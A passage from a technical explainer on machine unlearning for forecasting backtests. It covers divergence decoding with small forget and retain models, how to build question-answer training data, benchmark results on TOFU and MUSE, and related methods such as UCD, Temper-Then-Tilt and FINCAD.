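In a follow-up experiment with an image-generating model, Merchant and Levy randomly divided ImageNet's dog classes into a forget set and a retain set. At a moderate setting of divergence decoding, a judge model's average confidence that a picture showed the requested class fell from 97 to 20 per cent for the forget set but stayed at 96 per cent for the retain set. Because the split was random, it's hard to attribute that gap to the choice of dogs.

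A third set of deals, left out of both small models' training, would reveal side effects. Krishnan and colleagues kept such a group in their biography experiment. After the 20-million-weight model forgot where some people worked, its score on questions about this group fell by 25 points. An experiment with only a forget set and a retain set could miss that damage, because training on the retain set protects the model's answers about that set.

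It would also help to screen the deals with one set of wordings and measure forgetting with another. A researcher could keep a separate group for the deals that the small model knows, instead of discarding them, and report the results for famous and less famous deals side by side.

All of this needs more than 41 deals. Three equal sets would have fewer than 14 each, and grouping them by fame would leave only a handful in each group. Lowering the $5 billion threshold would add many deals, though the 27B model would recall a smaller share of them. A larger original model would probably recall more but would take more computing power to run.

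## Writing the question-answer pairs and finetuning on them

Merchant and Levy used divergence decoding to make Gemma 3 27B forget that Microsoft bought Activision Blizzard. They first taught the fact to a smaller model, the forget model, which mostly didn't know it. The forget model is used only to measure how much a model's logits change when it learns about the deal, not to make forecasts. If training raises its logit for "Activision" well above the retain model's, the gap is an estimate of what knowing about the deal adds, and the program subtracts a matching amount from the large model's logit. The forget model has to learn about the deal for there to be a gap to subtract.

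The method also needs the retain model, because finetuning changes more than the chosen facts. Both small models become more likely to talk about mergers and to answer in a certain style. These shared changes roughly cancel when the program subtracts one model's logits from the other's, as long as the two models had similar training. Here they did, because the two sets of deals are close enough in size. In their follow-up, Merchant and Levy used a benchmark with very unequal sets, so they trained the forget model on both sets and the retain model on the retain set alone.

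Teaching a fact is also easier than removing one. The usual penalty, $-\log p$ for the correct token, can't fall below zero, so training slows down as the model learns. Reversing the training raises the same penalty, which has no upper limit, so the model can keep getting worse. Merchant and Levy call their approach "learning over forgetting" and stress that ordinary finetuning software is enough. The drawback is that the forget model outputs exactly what someone wanted removed, which would be a problem for private data but not for public acquisitions.

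### Eight questions for each deal

Merchant and Levy wrote eight question templates, filled in the companies' names and the year for each deal, and had the larger Gemma model write the answers. Two templates ask for a general description of the deal, one asks when the acquirer announced it, and one asks which firm bought the company. The other four ask why the acquirer wanted the company, what strategic benefits it gained, how the deal helped its business strategy, and what synergies (savings or extra sales from combining the companies) people expected. This gives 160 pairs for the 20-deal set and 168 for the 21-deal set. The table shows three templates filled in for one deal, with invented answers.

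| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What firm bought Activision Blizzard in 2022? | Microsoft bought Activision Blizzard, in a deal worth $68.7 billion. |
| When did Microsoft announce the acquisition of Activision Blizzard? | Microsoft announced the acquisition on January 18, 2022. |
| Why did Microsoft acquire Activision Blizzard? | Microsoft wanted a stronger position in mobile gaming and more titles for its subscription service. |

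The answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.4, meaning that each logit was divided by 0.4 before the softmax step. This makes the gaps between logits two and a half times as large, so Activision's 84.4 per cent in the earlier three-word example would become 99.3 per cent. The model therefore stays close to its most likely answer, with a little variety in the wording.

All eight templates contain the name of the acquired company, but the forecasting test gives only the acquirer and asks the model for that name. Having the name in the question weakens the training, because the model can copy it into the answer and so already gives it a high probability. If that probability is 95 per cent, the size of the gradient on the name's logit is only 0.05, compared with 0.99 at 1 per cent. Merchant and Levy also mention "Who did Microsoft acquire in 2022?" as an example of their training data. That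 question asks for the acquired company, as the test does, but their list of eight templates doesn't include its form. The edited large model did name the forget-set companies less often, so at least some of the training carried over.

The four questions about reasons and benefits cause a different problem. Microsoft's interest in mobile gaming was publicly known in 2021, so a forecaster at the time could have used it. If the forget model learns it as part of the deal, the subtraction may suppress sound reasoning along with hindsight. General talk of growth and savings should cancel because it also appears in answers about other deals, but the details about Microsoft won't.

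### Why the training text consists of questions and answers

Merchant and Levy chose question-answer pairs after finding that the 4B models followed instructions unreliably once finetuned. These small models were chat models, which are trained to answer a user's request. Finetuning a chat model on plain articles teaches it to continue articles, so it may ramble when asked for two or three company names. Question-answer pairs keep the training close to how the researchers will use the model. The large model wrote the answers, so they also match its style, which matters when the program combines the models' logits.

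Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *OPT-OUT*, also chose question-answer pairs, for similar reasons. They wanted chat models to forget everything about a well-known person and could have trained on whole Wikipedia pages, but found that questions and answers worked more smoothly. Neither paper reports a measured comparison of the two formats, so the preference is based on practical experience rather than an experimental result.

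Divergence decoding doesn't require the format. For the news benchmark in their follow-up, Merchant and Levy used models without chat training and finetuned them directly on the benchmark's forget and retain sets.

### The training settings

Each training example contained the full question and answer, but Merchant and Levy counted the penalty only on the answer. This is called loss masking. If $A$ is the set of token positions in the answer, the quantity that training reduces is

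$$L = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The model still reads the question, because the question is part of $x_{<t}$, but a poor prediction inside the question costs nothing. The purpose is to keep the model from learning to write the questions. Without masking, it would see the same eight templates about 20 times in each pass through the data and would spend part of its training memorising them.

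Masking the questions has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. In five of the eight templates, the acquirer's name comes before the acquired company's, as in "Why did Microsoft acquire Activision Blizzard?" Predicting "Activision" after "Why did Microsoft acquire" is very close to what the forecasting test requires, and the model can't copy the name because it hasn't appeared yet. With masking, the model isn't trained on this prediction. A researcher could restore that training by adding a few pairs in which the acquired company appears only in the answer.

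The optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, was AdamW. It divides a running average of each weight's recent slopes by their typical size, so a weight with small but consistent slopes moves about as far as one with large slopes. It also shrinks all weights slightly at each step to discourage extreme values. AdamW is a standard choice for language models, and Choi and colleagues used it too.

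With AdamW, the learning rate roughly sets how far a weight can move in one step. Merchant and Levy started at $10^{-5}$ and lowered it on a cosine schedule. In its basic form, the rate at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

The learning rate falls to half its starting value halfway through training, and to about 15 per cent of that value three-quarters of the way through. The model makes most of its changes early and only small corrections at the end, so the last few examples don't have an outsized effect.

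Training lasted three epochs, or passes through the data. For the larger set, that is 504 question-answer pairs counting repeats, which is very little training for a model with 4 billion weights. With too few passes, the forget model won't learn the deals and its logits will barely differ from the retain model's. It may memorise the answers word for word and lose some of its general ability if there are too many. Choi and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of epochs, though for a different method. For the news benchmark, Merchant and Levy trained for ten epochs and set the learning rate so that the penalty fell by about half, which is a useful way to choose the rate for a new data set.

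### What the held-out questions can detect

While choosing these settings, Merchant and Levy randomly set aside one question per deal and trained on the other seven. They then trained the final models on all eight.

The held-out questions can reveal overfitting. If the penalty keeps falling on the training answers but starts to rise on the held-out ones, the model is memorising sentences instead of learning about the deal. The held-out questions can also show that a learning rate is too low for the model to learn the facts, or so high that training becomes unstable.

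However, every held-out question concerns a deal that the model has seen in seven other questions, some of them very similar. "Tell me about the acquisition" and "Describe the M&A deal" should get nearly the same answer, so success on one after training on the other proves little. Because no deals were held out, the check can't show whether training on some deals changes the model's answers about others. It also doesn't cover unrelated instructions or the forecasting question.

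Training the final models on all eight pairs per deal leaves no unused questions for checking them, so the researcher has to assume that settings chosen with seven pairs also suit eight. This is common practice, and understandable with so few pairs, but it would be safer to write separate wordings for training, tuning and testing.

### How the original wording affects later removal

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, studied whether the way a model first learns a fact affects how easy it is to remove. They finetuned models on 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 fictitious people, written in several formats, then tried to remove some of the facts while keeping the rest.

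The researchers scored each attempt by how well the model kept the other facts as the removal grew stronger. A score of 1 would mean that the model lost only the chosen facts, and 0.5 means that it lost the chosen facts and the other facts at the same rate. The table gives the scores for gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. They removed 100 randomly chosen facts in every row except the last.

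| How the model learned the facts | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording for every fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Three wordings for the facts to remove, one for the rest | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| One wording for the facts to remove, three for the rest | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Three wordings for every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| All of a person's facts woven into one paragraph | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
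| One paragraph, with a separate sentence for each fact | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Woven paragraphs, removing every fact about ten people | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Extra wordings made the target facts harder to remove and the other facts easier to keep. Repetition may partly explain this, because a fact with three wordings also appeared three times as often in training. Krishnan and colleagues found the same thing for frequent facts.

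Using three wordings for everything raised the score by about 0.03 on average across the paper's 20 comparisons, which include a second data set and a second removal method, and no score fell. But Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri's 2025 preprint of the same title also tested Llama3-8B, which the final version leaves out. With that model, extra wordings lowered the score in three of six comparisons. The benefit for removal is therefore small and may depend on the model.

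Packing facts together had a larger effect. When a paragraph mixed all of a person's facts together, gradient ascent could hardly separate them. Giving each fact its own sentence fixed most of the problem, even within a single paragraph. Removing everything about a person also worked better than removing scattered facts, though the two cases involved different facts.

News reports about acquisitions are much more like the woven paragraphs. An article on the Activision deal might also cover Xbox sales, Sony's objections and Microsoft's earlier purchases. Wu and colleagues didn't test facts learned in a model's original training, but if their result holds for those facts too, editing the large model's weights to remove one deal will tend to damage its other knowledge of the same companies. Divergence decoding avoids this because it doesn't change those weights. But the small models learn from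 whatever the answers contain, so a long reply to "Tell me about the acquisition" can teach the forget model the same mixture of facts. Short answers with one fact each would reduce the problem.

### How much data other researchers use

Eight pairs per deal is few compared with similar data sets. The *OPT-OUT* data set averages about 647 per person, with 15,651 pairs about 20 popular Wikipedia subjects to forget, such as Cristiano Ronaldo, and 90,954 about 144 related people to remember. Choi and colleagues also describe two smaller, earlier collections. One has 20 pairs for each of 200 invented authors, and the other has about 14 for each of 200 real celebrities (2,879 in total).

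Much of the difference comes from the aim. Choi and colleagues wanted to remove everything about a person, so they gave GPT-4o one Wikipedia paragraph at a time and asked for as many factual questions and answers as possible. They excluded open-ended questions and required each question to name the person instead of using a pronoun. A program then removed near-duplicates. An acquisition has far fewer facts, and an edit that only has to stop a model from naming a company may not need them all. Merchant and Levy used even less data in a second experiment, on how a model judges two airlines. Five questions about each airline in each of three years gave 30 pairs per small model.

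The choice of facts to keep may matter more than the number of pairs. For each person to be forgotten, Choi and colleagues picked ten others whose Wikipedia pages linked to and from that person's page. When the retain data contained only general instructions, models forgot the targets roughly as well but were much worse at remembering related people. Merchant and Levy's retain set contains other deals but no other facts about the companies whose deals are being forgotten. For the Activision deal, it would be useful to add pairs stating that Activision publishes Call of Duty, or that Microsoft bought Mojang in 2014.

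### Signs of bad training data

Some answers may be wrong. Choi and colleagues had people check the pairs about one person, and 99.7 per cent of the answers in the forget set matched the source passage. That figure doesn't carry over to the acquisition data, because GPT-4o was given the passage and Gemma answered from memory. The screening tested whether Gemma could name the acquired companies, but not whether it could give the right dates, prices or expected savings. Contradictions between answers about the same deal, such as two different announcement dates, are an easy warning sign. A person could read all 328 answers and compare the dates with the deals database.

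An error in a detail does limited harm to a forget model. If the large model has learned the same wrong date, subtracting it even makes sense. A wrong company name is more serious, because the program would suppress an unrelated company. Errors matter most when a researcher wants to overwrite a fact, since the edited model will repeat the wrong answer it was trained on.

A learned answer format is harder to spot by reading the data. If every answer begins "Microsoft acquired", the model may start that way whatever the question, or bring up mergers when asked about something else. A researcher can check for this by asking the two small models and the unfinetuned 4B model the same unrelated questions. If the two small models answer in different styles, the difference between their logits will partly reflect style rather than knowledge.

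The model may also have learned a fact only in the wording it saw. Wu and colleagues measured this before removing any facts. When trained on one wording per fact, Llama2-7B completed the training sentences with an average probability of 0.95, but new wordings of the same facts with only 0.47. Training on three wordings per fact raised the probability for new wordings to 0.68, and for Gemma2-2B it raised it from 0.39 to 0.61. More repetition probably doesn't explain this gain, because both models had already learned the single wordings almost perfectly.

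This is a stronger reason to use several wordings than the small gain in later removal. A forget model that recalls the Activision deal only when the question mentions Activision won't help much when the large model has to choose a company for Microsoft to buy. Before combining the models, a researcher should ask the forget model which companies Microsoft agreed to buy in 2022. If it can't name them, the training data needs more questions that give the buyer and ask for the company it agreed to buy. The exact forecasting prompt should stay out of the training data, so that the final test doesn't just measure how well the small models memorised it.

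## Shifting the large model's logits with two small finetuned models

Once the forget model and the retain model are ready, the large model needs no training. All three models receive the same prompt, and each produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A program combines the three lists of logits into one and uses it to pick the next token. It then adds that token to each model's input and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

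Merchant and Levy give two rules for combining the lists. The linear rule is

$$\hat{\ell}_Q = \ell_P + \alpha\,(\ell_q - \ell_p)$$

where $\ell_P$, $\ell_q$ and $\ell_p$ are the logits of the original model, the retain model and the forget model. The result, $\hat{\ell}_Q$, is an estimate of the retrained model's logits. The researcher chooses $\alpha$, a positive number that sets the strength of the correction.

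The following invented example has a vocabulary of three names. The gaps between the large model's logits are the same as in the example near the start, so Activision's probability again begins at 84.4 per cent.

| | Activision | Zynga | Sega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's logits | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Forget model's logits | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Retain model's logits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retain minus forget | −2 | 0 | 0 |
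| Probabilities without correction | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Probabilities at α = 1 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% |
| Probabilities at α = 2 | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% |

The same rule can be written with probabilities. A logit is the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that every token at that position shares, so the constants cancel. Replacing logits with log-probabilities and taking exponentials gives

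$$\hat{Q}(x) \propto P(x)\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]^{\alpha}$$

In the example, the forget model gives Activision 78.7 per cent and the retain model gives it 33.3 per cent, a ratio of 0.42. The ratio for both Zynga and Sega is 3.13. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios and rescaling them to sum to one gives 42.2, 42.2 and 15.5 per cent again.

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, published the same linear rule six months before Merchant and Levy's first paper, and they show when it is exact. Suppose that for every token

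$$\log p - \log q = m\,(\log P - \log Q)$$

so that learning the forgotten facts changes the small model's preferences in the same direction as the large model's, but by $m$ times as much. Setting $\alpha = 1/m$ then turns the corrected log-probability into exactly $\log Q$. Suriyakumar and colleagues accept that strict proportionality is probably too much to expect, and argue that the rule still works when it holds roughly.

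### What the small models need to know

The method depends on a difference between the two small models' logits. Suppose the small model could already name the Activision deal before any finetuning, and scored the three names 3, 1 and 1. Training on the deal might raise Activision's logit to 3.2 in the forget model while it stays at 3 in the retain model, so the correction is only −0.2. Activision's probability falls to 81.6 per cent at α = 1 and 78.4 per cent at α = 2. Getting it down to 42 per cent would take α = 10, which would also multiply every accidental difference between the small models by ten. This is why Merchant and Levy dropped the deals that the 4B model could already name.

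The gap can also have the wrong sign. When the Activision deal is in the forget set, the retain model learns that Oracle bought NetSuite and the forget model doesn't. If the large model gives NetSuite and two rivals logits of 4, 2 and 1, and the retain model's logit for NetSuite is 2 higher than the forget model's, the linear rule raises NetSuite's probability from 84.4 to 97.6 per cent at α = 1. The corrected model then has more hindsight about NetSuite than the original did. Comparing forgotten deals with retained ones would also exaggerate the forgetting, because part of the difference would come from the retained deals' probabilities going up.

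Training the forget model on both sets, as in Merchant and Levy's follow-up, should prevent this. Both small models would then have learned about NetSuite, so their logits on it would roughly cancel when subtracted.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested another remedy, which lowers a token's score when the forget model finds it more likely than the retain model does, but never raises one. In the three-name example, this one-sided rule leaves Activision at 69.6 per cent instead of 42.2 because it doesn't raise the scores of Zynga and Sega. The rule was also weaker on MUSE, a benchmark that includes BBC news articles. With it, their 13-billion-weight model scored 27.1 for repeating the forgotten articles word for word, compared with 20.5 under the ordinary linear rule and 21.0 for a retrained model.

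### Names of several tokens

The program applies the correction one token at a time, so the effect depends on which token of a name it corrects. Suppose the large model gives the first token of a two-token name 60 per cent and the second token 95 per cent after it, which makes 57 per cent for the whole name. A logit shift of −2 on the first token cuts this to 16 per cent. The same shift on the second token only cuts it to 43 per cent, because the large model gives that token such a high probability. It also raises the chance of an answer with the right first token but a different continuation, from 3 to 17 per cent, and some of those answers will be names of companies that don't exist.

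The small models' logits therefore need to differ at the start of the name, while the choice of company is still open. After "Activision", both models will give "Blizzard" a high probability whether or not they have learned about the deal. But lowering the first token's logit can affect other companies too. A correction to "Time", aimed at Time Warner Cable, makes every answer that starts with "Time" less likely. The large model can also name the same company starting with a different token, for example by writing the name in capitals or using just "Blizzard". The correction covers these variants only if the forget model was also trained to make them more likely.

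### Barring tokens outright

Merchant and Levy's rank rule ignores the size of the gap. At each step it sorts all tokens by $\ell_p - \ell_q$ and bars the $k$ tokens at the top of the list:

$$\hat{\ell}_Q(x) = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } \ell_p(x) - \ell_q(x) \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ \ell_P(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $k = 1$ in the three-name example, Activision's probability drops to zero, Zynga's rises to 73.1 per cent and Sega's to 26.9 per cent. The result would be the same if the gap were 0.2 instead of 2, so the rank rule can still work when the small model had only partly learned the deal. It also works however high a probability the large model gives Activision.

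The drawback is that the rule bars $k$ tokens at every step, even when the small models don't disagree about anything important. In a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, most of the barred ones would not have appeared anyway, but a large $k$ will sometimes remove a word that the answer needs. A barred name also gets a probability of exactly zero, which is the wrong forecast for any company that was a plausible choice.

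An infinite penalty would make some benchmark scores meaningless, so in their 2026 tests Merchant and Levy instead give each barred token the $k$th highest logit in the large model's original list. With $k = 20$, a barred token ties with the token the large model originally ranked twentieth. With $k = 1$, it gets the highest logit, so a token that already ranked first keeps its original logit.

### Choosing the strength on invented authors

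To choose α or $k$ properly, a researcher needs a retrained model to compare with. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *TOFU*, that makes one practical to train. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, specifying details such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs so that the authors would differ. No model can have learned about them in its earlier training. A researcher can therefore finetune one copy of a model on all 200 authors and another on only 180, and use the second as the retrained model for the task of forgetting the other 20.

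Merchant and Levy used Llama 3.1 8B as the large model and two copies of Llama 3.2 1B as the small ones. They scored the results with the framework described in *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025). The forgetting score combines four measures of how little the model still reproduces or prefers the true answers about the authors it was meant to forget. The utility score combines the model's remaining knowledge with the fluency of its answers, relative to the original model.

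The privacy score is the most useful for a forecaster. It comes from membership inference attacks, which use a model's probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data. The score is close to 1 when the attacks give the same results on the edited model as on the retrained one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so one low score pulls it down sharply.

| | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
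|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| α = 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| α = 1.4 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| α = 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| α = 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| α = 4.0 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

The retrained model's forgetting score is only 0.53, because a model can get partial credit on questions about people it was never trained on. The linear rule comes closest to the retrained model at about α = 1.4. Beyond that, the forgetting score keeps rising but the privacy score falls, because the true answers become less likely than they would be in a model never trained on them, and the attacks can detect this too.

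Between α = 1.4 and α = 4, the extra forgetting makes up for the lost privacy, so the overall score barely changes and hides the problem. The rank rule with $k = 20$ scores 0.85 overall, which is higher than the retrained model. Since the retrained model is the target, the higher score comes from forgetting too much (0.80 against 0.53). Dorna and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they ranked other methods without the privacy score. The top method, with 0.87 against the retrained model's 0.58, was a version of gradient ascent whose privacy score was about 0.003. A forecaster should choose the setting with the best privacy score and check that its forgetting score is near the retrained model's.

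The best α also depends on the small models. With a 3B pair, the privacy score peaked at 0.97 at α = 1.2 and fell to 0.75 at α = 1.5. That fits Suriyakumar and colleagues' formula if the 3B models reproduce more of the large model's gap. But on MUSE questions the best α rose with the size of the small models, from 0.8 with a 1.3B pair to 1.0 with a 2.7B pair. A sweep from about 0.5 to 2 would cover all these results.

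The effect of $k$ is less predictable. With the 1B pair, the forgetting score was 0.80 at $k = 20$, 0.63 at $k = 50$, 0.85 at $k = 100$ and 0.67 at $k = 200$. Merchant and Levy don't explain why it fluctuates. Utility fell from 0.95 at $k = 20$ to 0.71 at $k = 1000$.

Merchant and Levy had no retrained model to guide these choices for the acquisitions, but they checked general knowledge on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Gemma 3 27B scored 77.9 per cent on its own, 77.6 with α = 2 and 75.1 with $k = 250$. The correction therefore did little damage to general knowledge, but these scores don't measure whether α = 2 gives the right probabilities for company names. A suitable α could be found by copying TOFU's design, which would mean teaching the large model some invented acquisitions and then choosing the α that returns its forecasts to what they were before. That α would only be a starting point,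 because facts from a model's original training may need a different setting.

### When a forecast should stay at 20 per cent

Suppose again that a retrained model would give Activision 20 per cent. In the three-name example, the linear rule matches this at about α = 1.54. Each further unit of α divides Activision's odds by about 7.4, so the forecast drops to 9 per cent at α = 2 and 1.3 per cent at α = 3.

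This is over-unlearning, though the answers may still look sensible. In a backtest, over-unlearning makes the model look like a worse forecaster than it is, because it lowers the probability the model assigns to the events that later happened.

Using a single α for a whole list of deals makes this harder to avoid. For example, two deals might both start at 84.4 per cent and need to fall to about 21 per cent, which takes a logit shift of −3. The small models' gap is −3 for one deal and −1.5 for the other. With α = 1.5, the corrected probabilities are 5.7 and 36.3 per cent. They have the correct average of 21 per cent, but both are badly wrong. A researcher who checks only how often the model names the companies on average would miss these errors.

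### Mismatched formats and tokenizers

The correction makes sense only if all three models are at the same point in the answer. In Merchant and Levy's example, they ask for share recommendations and the large model writes a numbered list with a company name after "1.", but a small model may have learned to put a ticker symbol or a bullet there. The difference between the small models' logits at that position may then be mostly noise. If only one small model follows the large model's format, the correction can push the answer in an unintended direction. Merchant and Levy advise retuning how the small models follow instructions. Starting the answer for the models with words such as "Microsoft might most consider acquiring" should also help, since only a company name fits next.

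The models also need to split text into tokens the same way, or the program can't match up their logits. Gemma 3 27B and 4B share a tokenizer, the component that does this. For models from different families, Merchant and Levy built a translation table that matches each small-model token to large-model tokens with the same text or, failing that, the same beginning. For example, the small model's token "abcd" would pass its correction to the large model's "abcd", "abcde" and "abcdef".

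The TOFU scores don't support the paper's claim that small models from other families stay close to the same-family results. When small OLMo, Gemma and Qwen models corrected a Llama model, the best overall scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.59, compared with 0.78 to 0.85 for same-family pairs and 0.63 for plain gradient ascent. Divergence decoding is therefore better suited to large models that have small models in the same family.

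### When the large model is almost certain

*Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related method that replaces the ratio $q/p$ with a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text belongs to the retain set. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by a perfect classifier's estimates would give exactly the retrained model's probabilities. Real classifiers make small errors, which matter most when the large model is nearly certain of the forgotten answer.

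Suppose the large model gives the forgotten name a probability of 99.9 per cent and a single alternative 0.1 per cent. The classifier should score the name 0 but scores it 0.01, and it correctly scores the alternative 1. Multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.00999 and 0.001, so after rescaling, the name still has a probability of 91 per cent.

Block and colleagues prove a general version of this. They show that the error on forgotten material is at most

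$$\lVert p_f \rVert_\infty \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}}$$

where $\lVert p_f \rVert_\infty$ is the height of the highest peak in the distribution of forgotten texts, $\delta$ is the classifier's excess error and $\gamma$ is the forgotten share of the data. They also construct cases in which the error really does grow in proportion to the peak, so a better proof could not remove the problem.

Their remedy is to flatten the large model's probabilities first, by raising them to the power $1/T$ with $T$ greater than 1. In the example, $T = 2$ cuts the name's final probability from 91 to 24 per cent. The theorems are about classifiers and don't strictly cover a pair of small models. But the same peak in the large model's probabilities multiplies any error in $q/p$, which is another reason to expect trouble with very famous deals.

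However, flattening also affects everything else the model says. When the task was to forget 5 per cent of the authors in TOFU, this method matched the retrained model more closely than the ten others Block and colleagues tried, which didn't include divergence decoding. The model's written answers about the retained authors also stayed almost perfect, but the average length-adjusted probability it gave to the correct answers about them fell from 0.99 to 0.42. Someone reading only the text would hardly notice, but a forecaster using the probabilities would get badly distorted numbers.

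### The extra computing

A language model with $N$ weights needs roughly $2N$ arithmetic operations for each token. Adding two small models with $n$ weights each raises this to $2(N + 2n)$, an increase of $2n/N$. For two 4B models beside a 27B one, that is 8/27, or about 30 per cent. Merchant and Levy timed more than 1,200 combinations of models and found that the measured increase was close to $2n/N$.

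The small models can add much less delay than computation, because they can run on other chips at the same time as the large model. On machines with eight data-centre GPUs, answers usually took less than 0.1 per cent longer, and up to about 0.5 per cent longer for the smaller of the large models with the biggest vocabulary. A researcher with one GPU has to run the three models in turn and can expect to wait about 30 per cent longer. That GPU also needs enough memory for 35 billion weights instead of 27 billion.

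Merchant and Levy also tried replacing the small models with trigram models, which predict each token from the previous two and add almost no computation. The trigram models were good at stopping the large model from repeating news articles word for word but failed almost completely on TOFU, so they are unlikely to help with questions about acquisitions.

Training the two small models takes less memory than finetuning the large one. Suriyakumar and colleagues used Llama2-70B as the large model and trained the small models on two 48 GB L40S cards, but they needed four much larger H200 cards to run all three models together. NPO, a common unlearning method that finetunes the large model itself, ran out of memory even on eight H200s.

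### Earlier ways of steering logits

DExperts (2021) added the difference between two models' logits to control the style of a model's text, using an "expert" trained on the kind of writing the researchers wanted and an "anti-expert" trained on the kind they didn't. Offset unlearning (2025) applied a similar correction to forgetting. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) proposed ULD, which subtracts the logits of a single helper model. Merchant and Levy add the rank rule and a way to train the large model to imitate the corrected output.

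In Merchant and Levy's TOFU comparison, ULD scored 0.40 overall and offset unlearning 0.28, against 0.78 for their linear rule. These figures probably understate how well the older methods work. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a test for differences from the retrained model, so higher is better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reports a forget quality of 0.99 for ULD when forgetting 1 per cent of the authors. Block and colleagues got 0.17 when they used ULD to forget 5 per cent of the authors and 0.01 for 10 per cent. The larger forget sets and the different model may explain some of the drop, but researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's.

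UCD, by Suriyakumar and colleagues, is the method closest to divergence decoding. In one example that illustrates its aim, they asked for the name of a TOFU author born in Baku on 13 April 1970. The original model answered "Elvin Mammadov". A retrained model that had never seen this author made up the name "Leyla Qasimova", and the corrected model gave the same name. This is a single example chosen by the researchers, but it shows a correction recovering the retrained model's guess, not merely hiding the true answer.

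### FINCAD: contrasting one model with itself

All of these methods need at least one extra finetuned model. FINCAD, which *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* introduced in May 2026, needs none. It runs the same model on two prompts. One contains the financial data that an investor would have had on a given date. The other leaves out the data and tells the model to recall what happened. The program combines the two lists of logits as

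$$\ell_{\text{data}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{data}} - \ell_{\text{memory}})$$

This has the same form as the linear rule, with the memory prompt in place of the forget model. An automatic search chooses the wording of the memory prompt for each model by testing different instructions on up to 200 share-price movements from 2005 to 2015. It keeps the instruction that makes the model recall their direction most accurately.

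FINCAD also sets a separate α for each company and date. It has the model complete a sentence such as "After 1 June 2018, Nvidia stock went" and compares the logits for "up" and "down". The correction is strong when the model is more confident about that date than it usually is about the company, and when its confidence varies widely between dates. Equal confidence about every date suggests a general opinion of the company, which an investor could legitimately have held at the time.

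The paper tested five models with 7 to 14 billion weights as traders of Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon stock, giving each model $100,000 per company. Trading Nvidia from 2010 to 2020, a period that the models' training text covers, Qwen2.5-14B turned $100,000 into $1,089,000 without correction and $237,000 with FINCAD. Across the five stocks, FINCAD reduced Qwen2.5-14B's final value by an average of 45 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for Phi-4, a Microsoft model of similar size.

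Lower profits alone don't prove that FINCAD removed hindsight, since any interference that made the model trade badly would lower them too. The paper therefore repeated the test on 2025, after the models' training text ended. For the same five shares, Phi-4's results didn't change and Qwen's changed for only two. But Phi-4's α was zero on every day of that test, so the correction never ran and the result can't show whether running it does harm. The pattern was also less consistent for smaller companies. With shares in Boston Beer, FINCAD lowered Phi-4's final value by 19 per cent in the earlier period but raised it by 16 per cent in 2025.

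A further experiment tested whether FINCAD makes backtests better at identifying good models. The researchers ranked eleven models by their risk-adjusted returns on a fund that tracks the S&P 500, once for 2010 to 2020 and once for 2025. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.78 without correction and 0.85 with FINCAD. It fell to 0.55 when the researchers hid the company names and to 0.48 when they gave the models a stronger instruction not to use later knowledge. The gain from FINCAD is modest, comes from one run per model, and disappears if Qwen2.5-14B is left out.

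With a fixed α, four of the five models either improved their average score on general tests or lost less than two points. DeepSeek-7B's average fell by 4.3 points, mainly because its score on school mathematics problems dropped by 21 points.

FINCAD suits a researcher who wants to discount a whole period of share prices and can't list the facts to remove. It uses more compute than a pair of small models because the second prompt goes through the full-sized model. It would also need changes to handle the Activision question, because that prompt contains no financial data to contrast with what the model has memorized, and a test of "up" against "down" can't measure how well the model has memorized which company Microsoft bought.

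## Changing the large model's own weights

Divergence decoding requires running two small models alongside the large one. Finetuning the large model itself produces a single set of weights that anyone can run as usual. The training can push the model away from the answer it learned or towards a different one.

In the three-name example, the original model is asked what Microsoft will probably buy in 2022 and gives Activision 84.4 per cent, Zynga 11.4 and Sega 4.2. Suppose a retrained model would give Activision about 21 per cent. A good removal method would bring the original model's probability for Activision down to that level and leave it there.

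### Four losses for removing an answer

Finetuning lowers a quantity called the loss, and the choice of loss determines how hard each step pushes each logit. Let $P$ be the original model, $P_\theta$ the same model as training changes it, $x$ a question and $y$ the answer to forget. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

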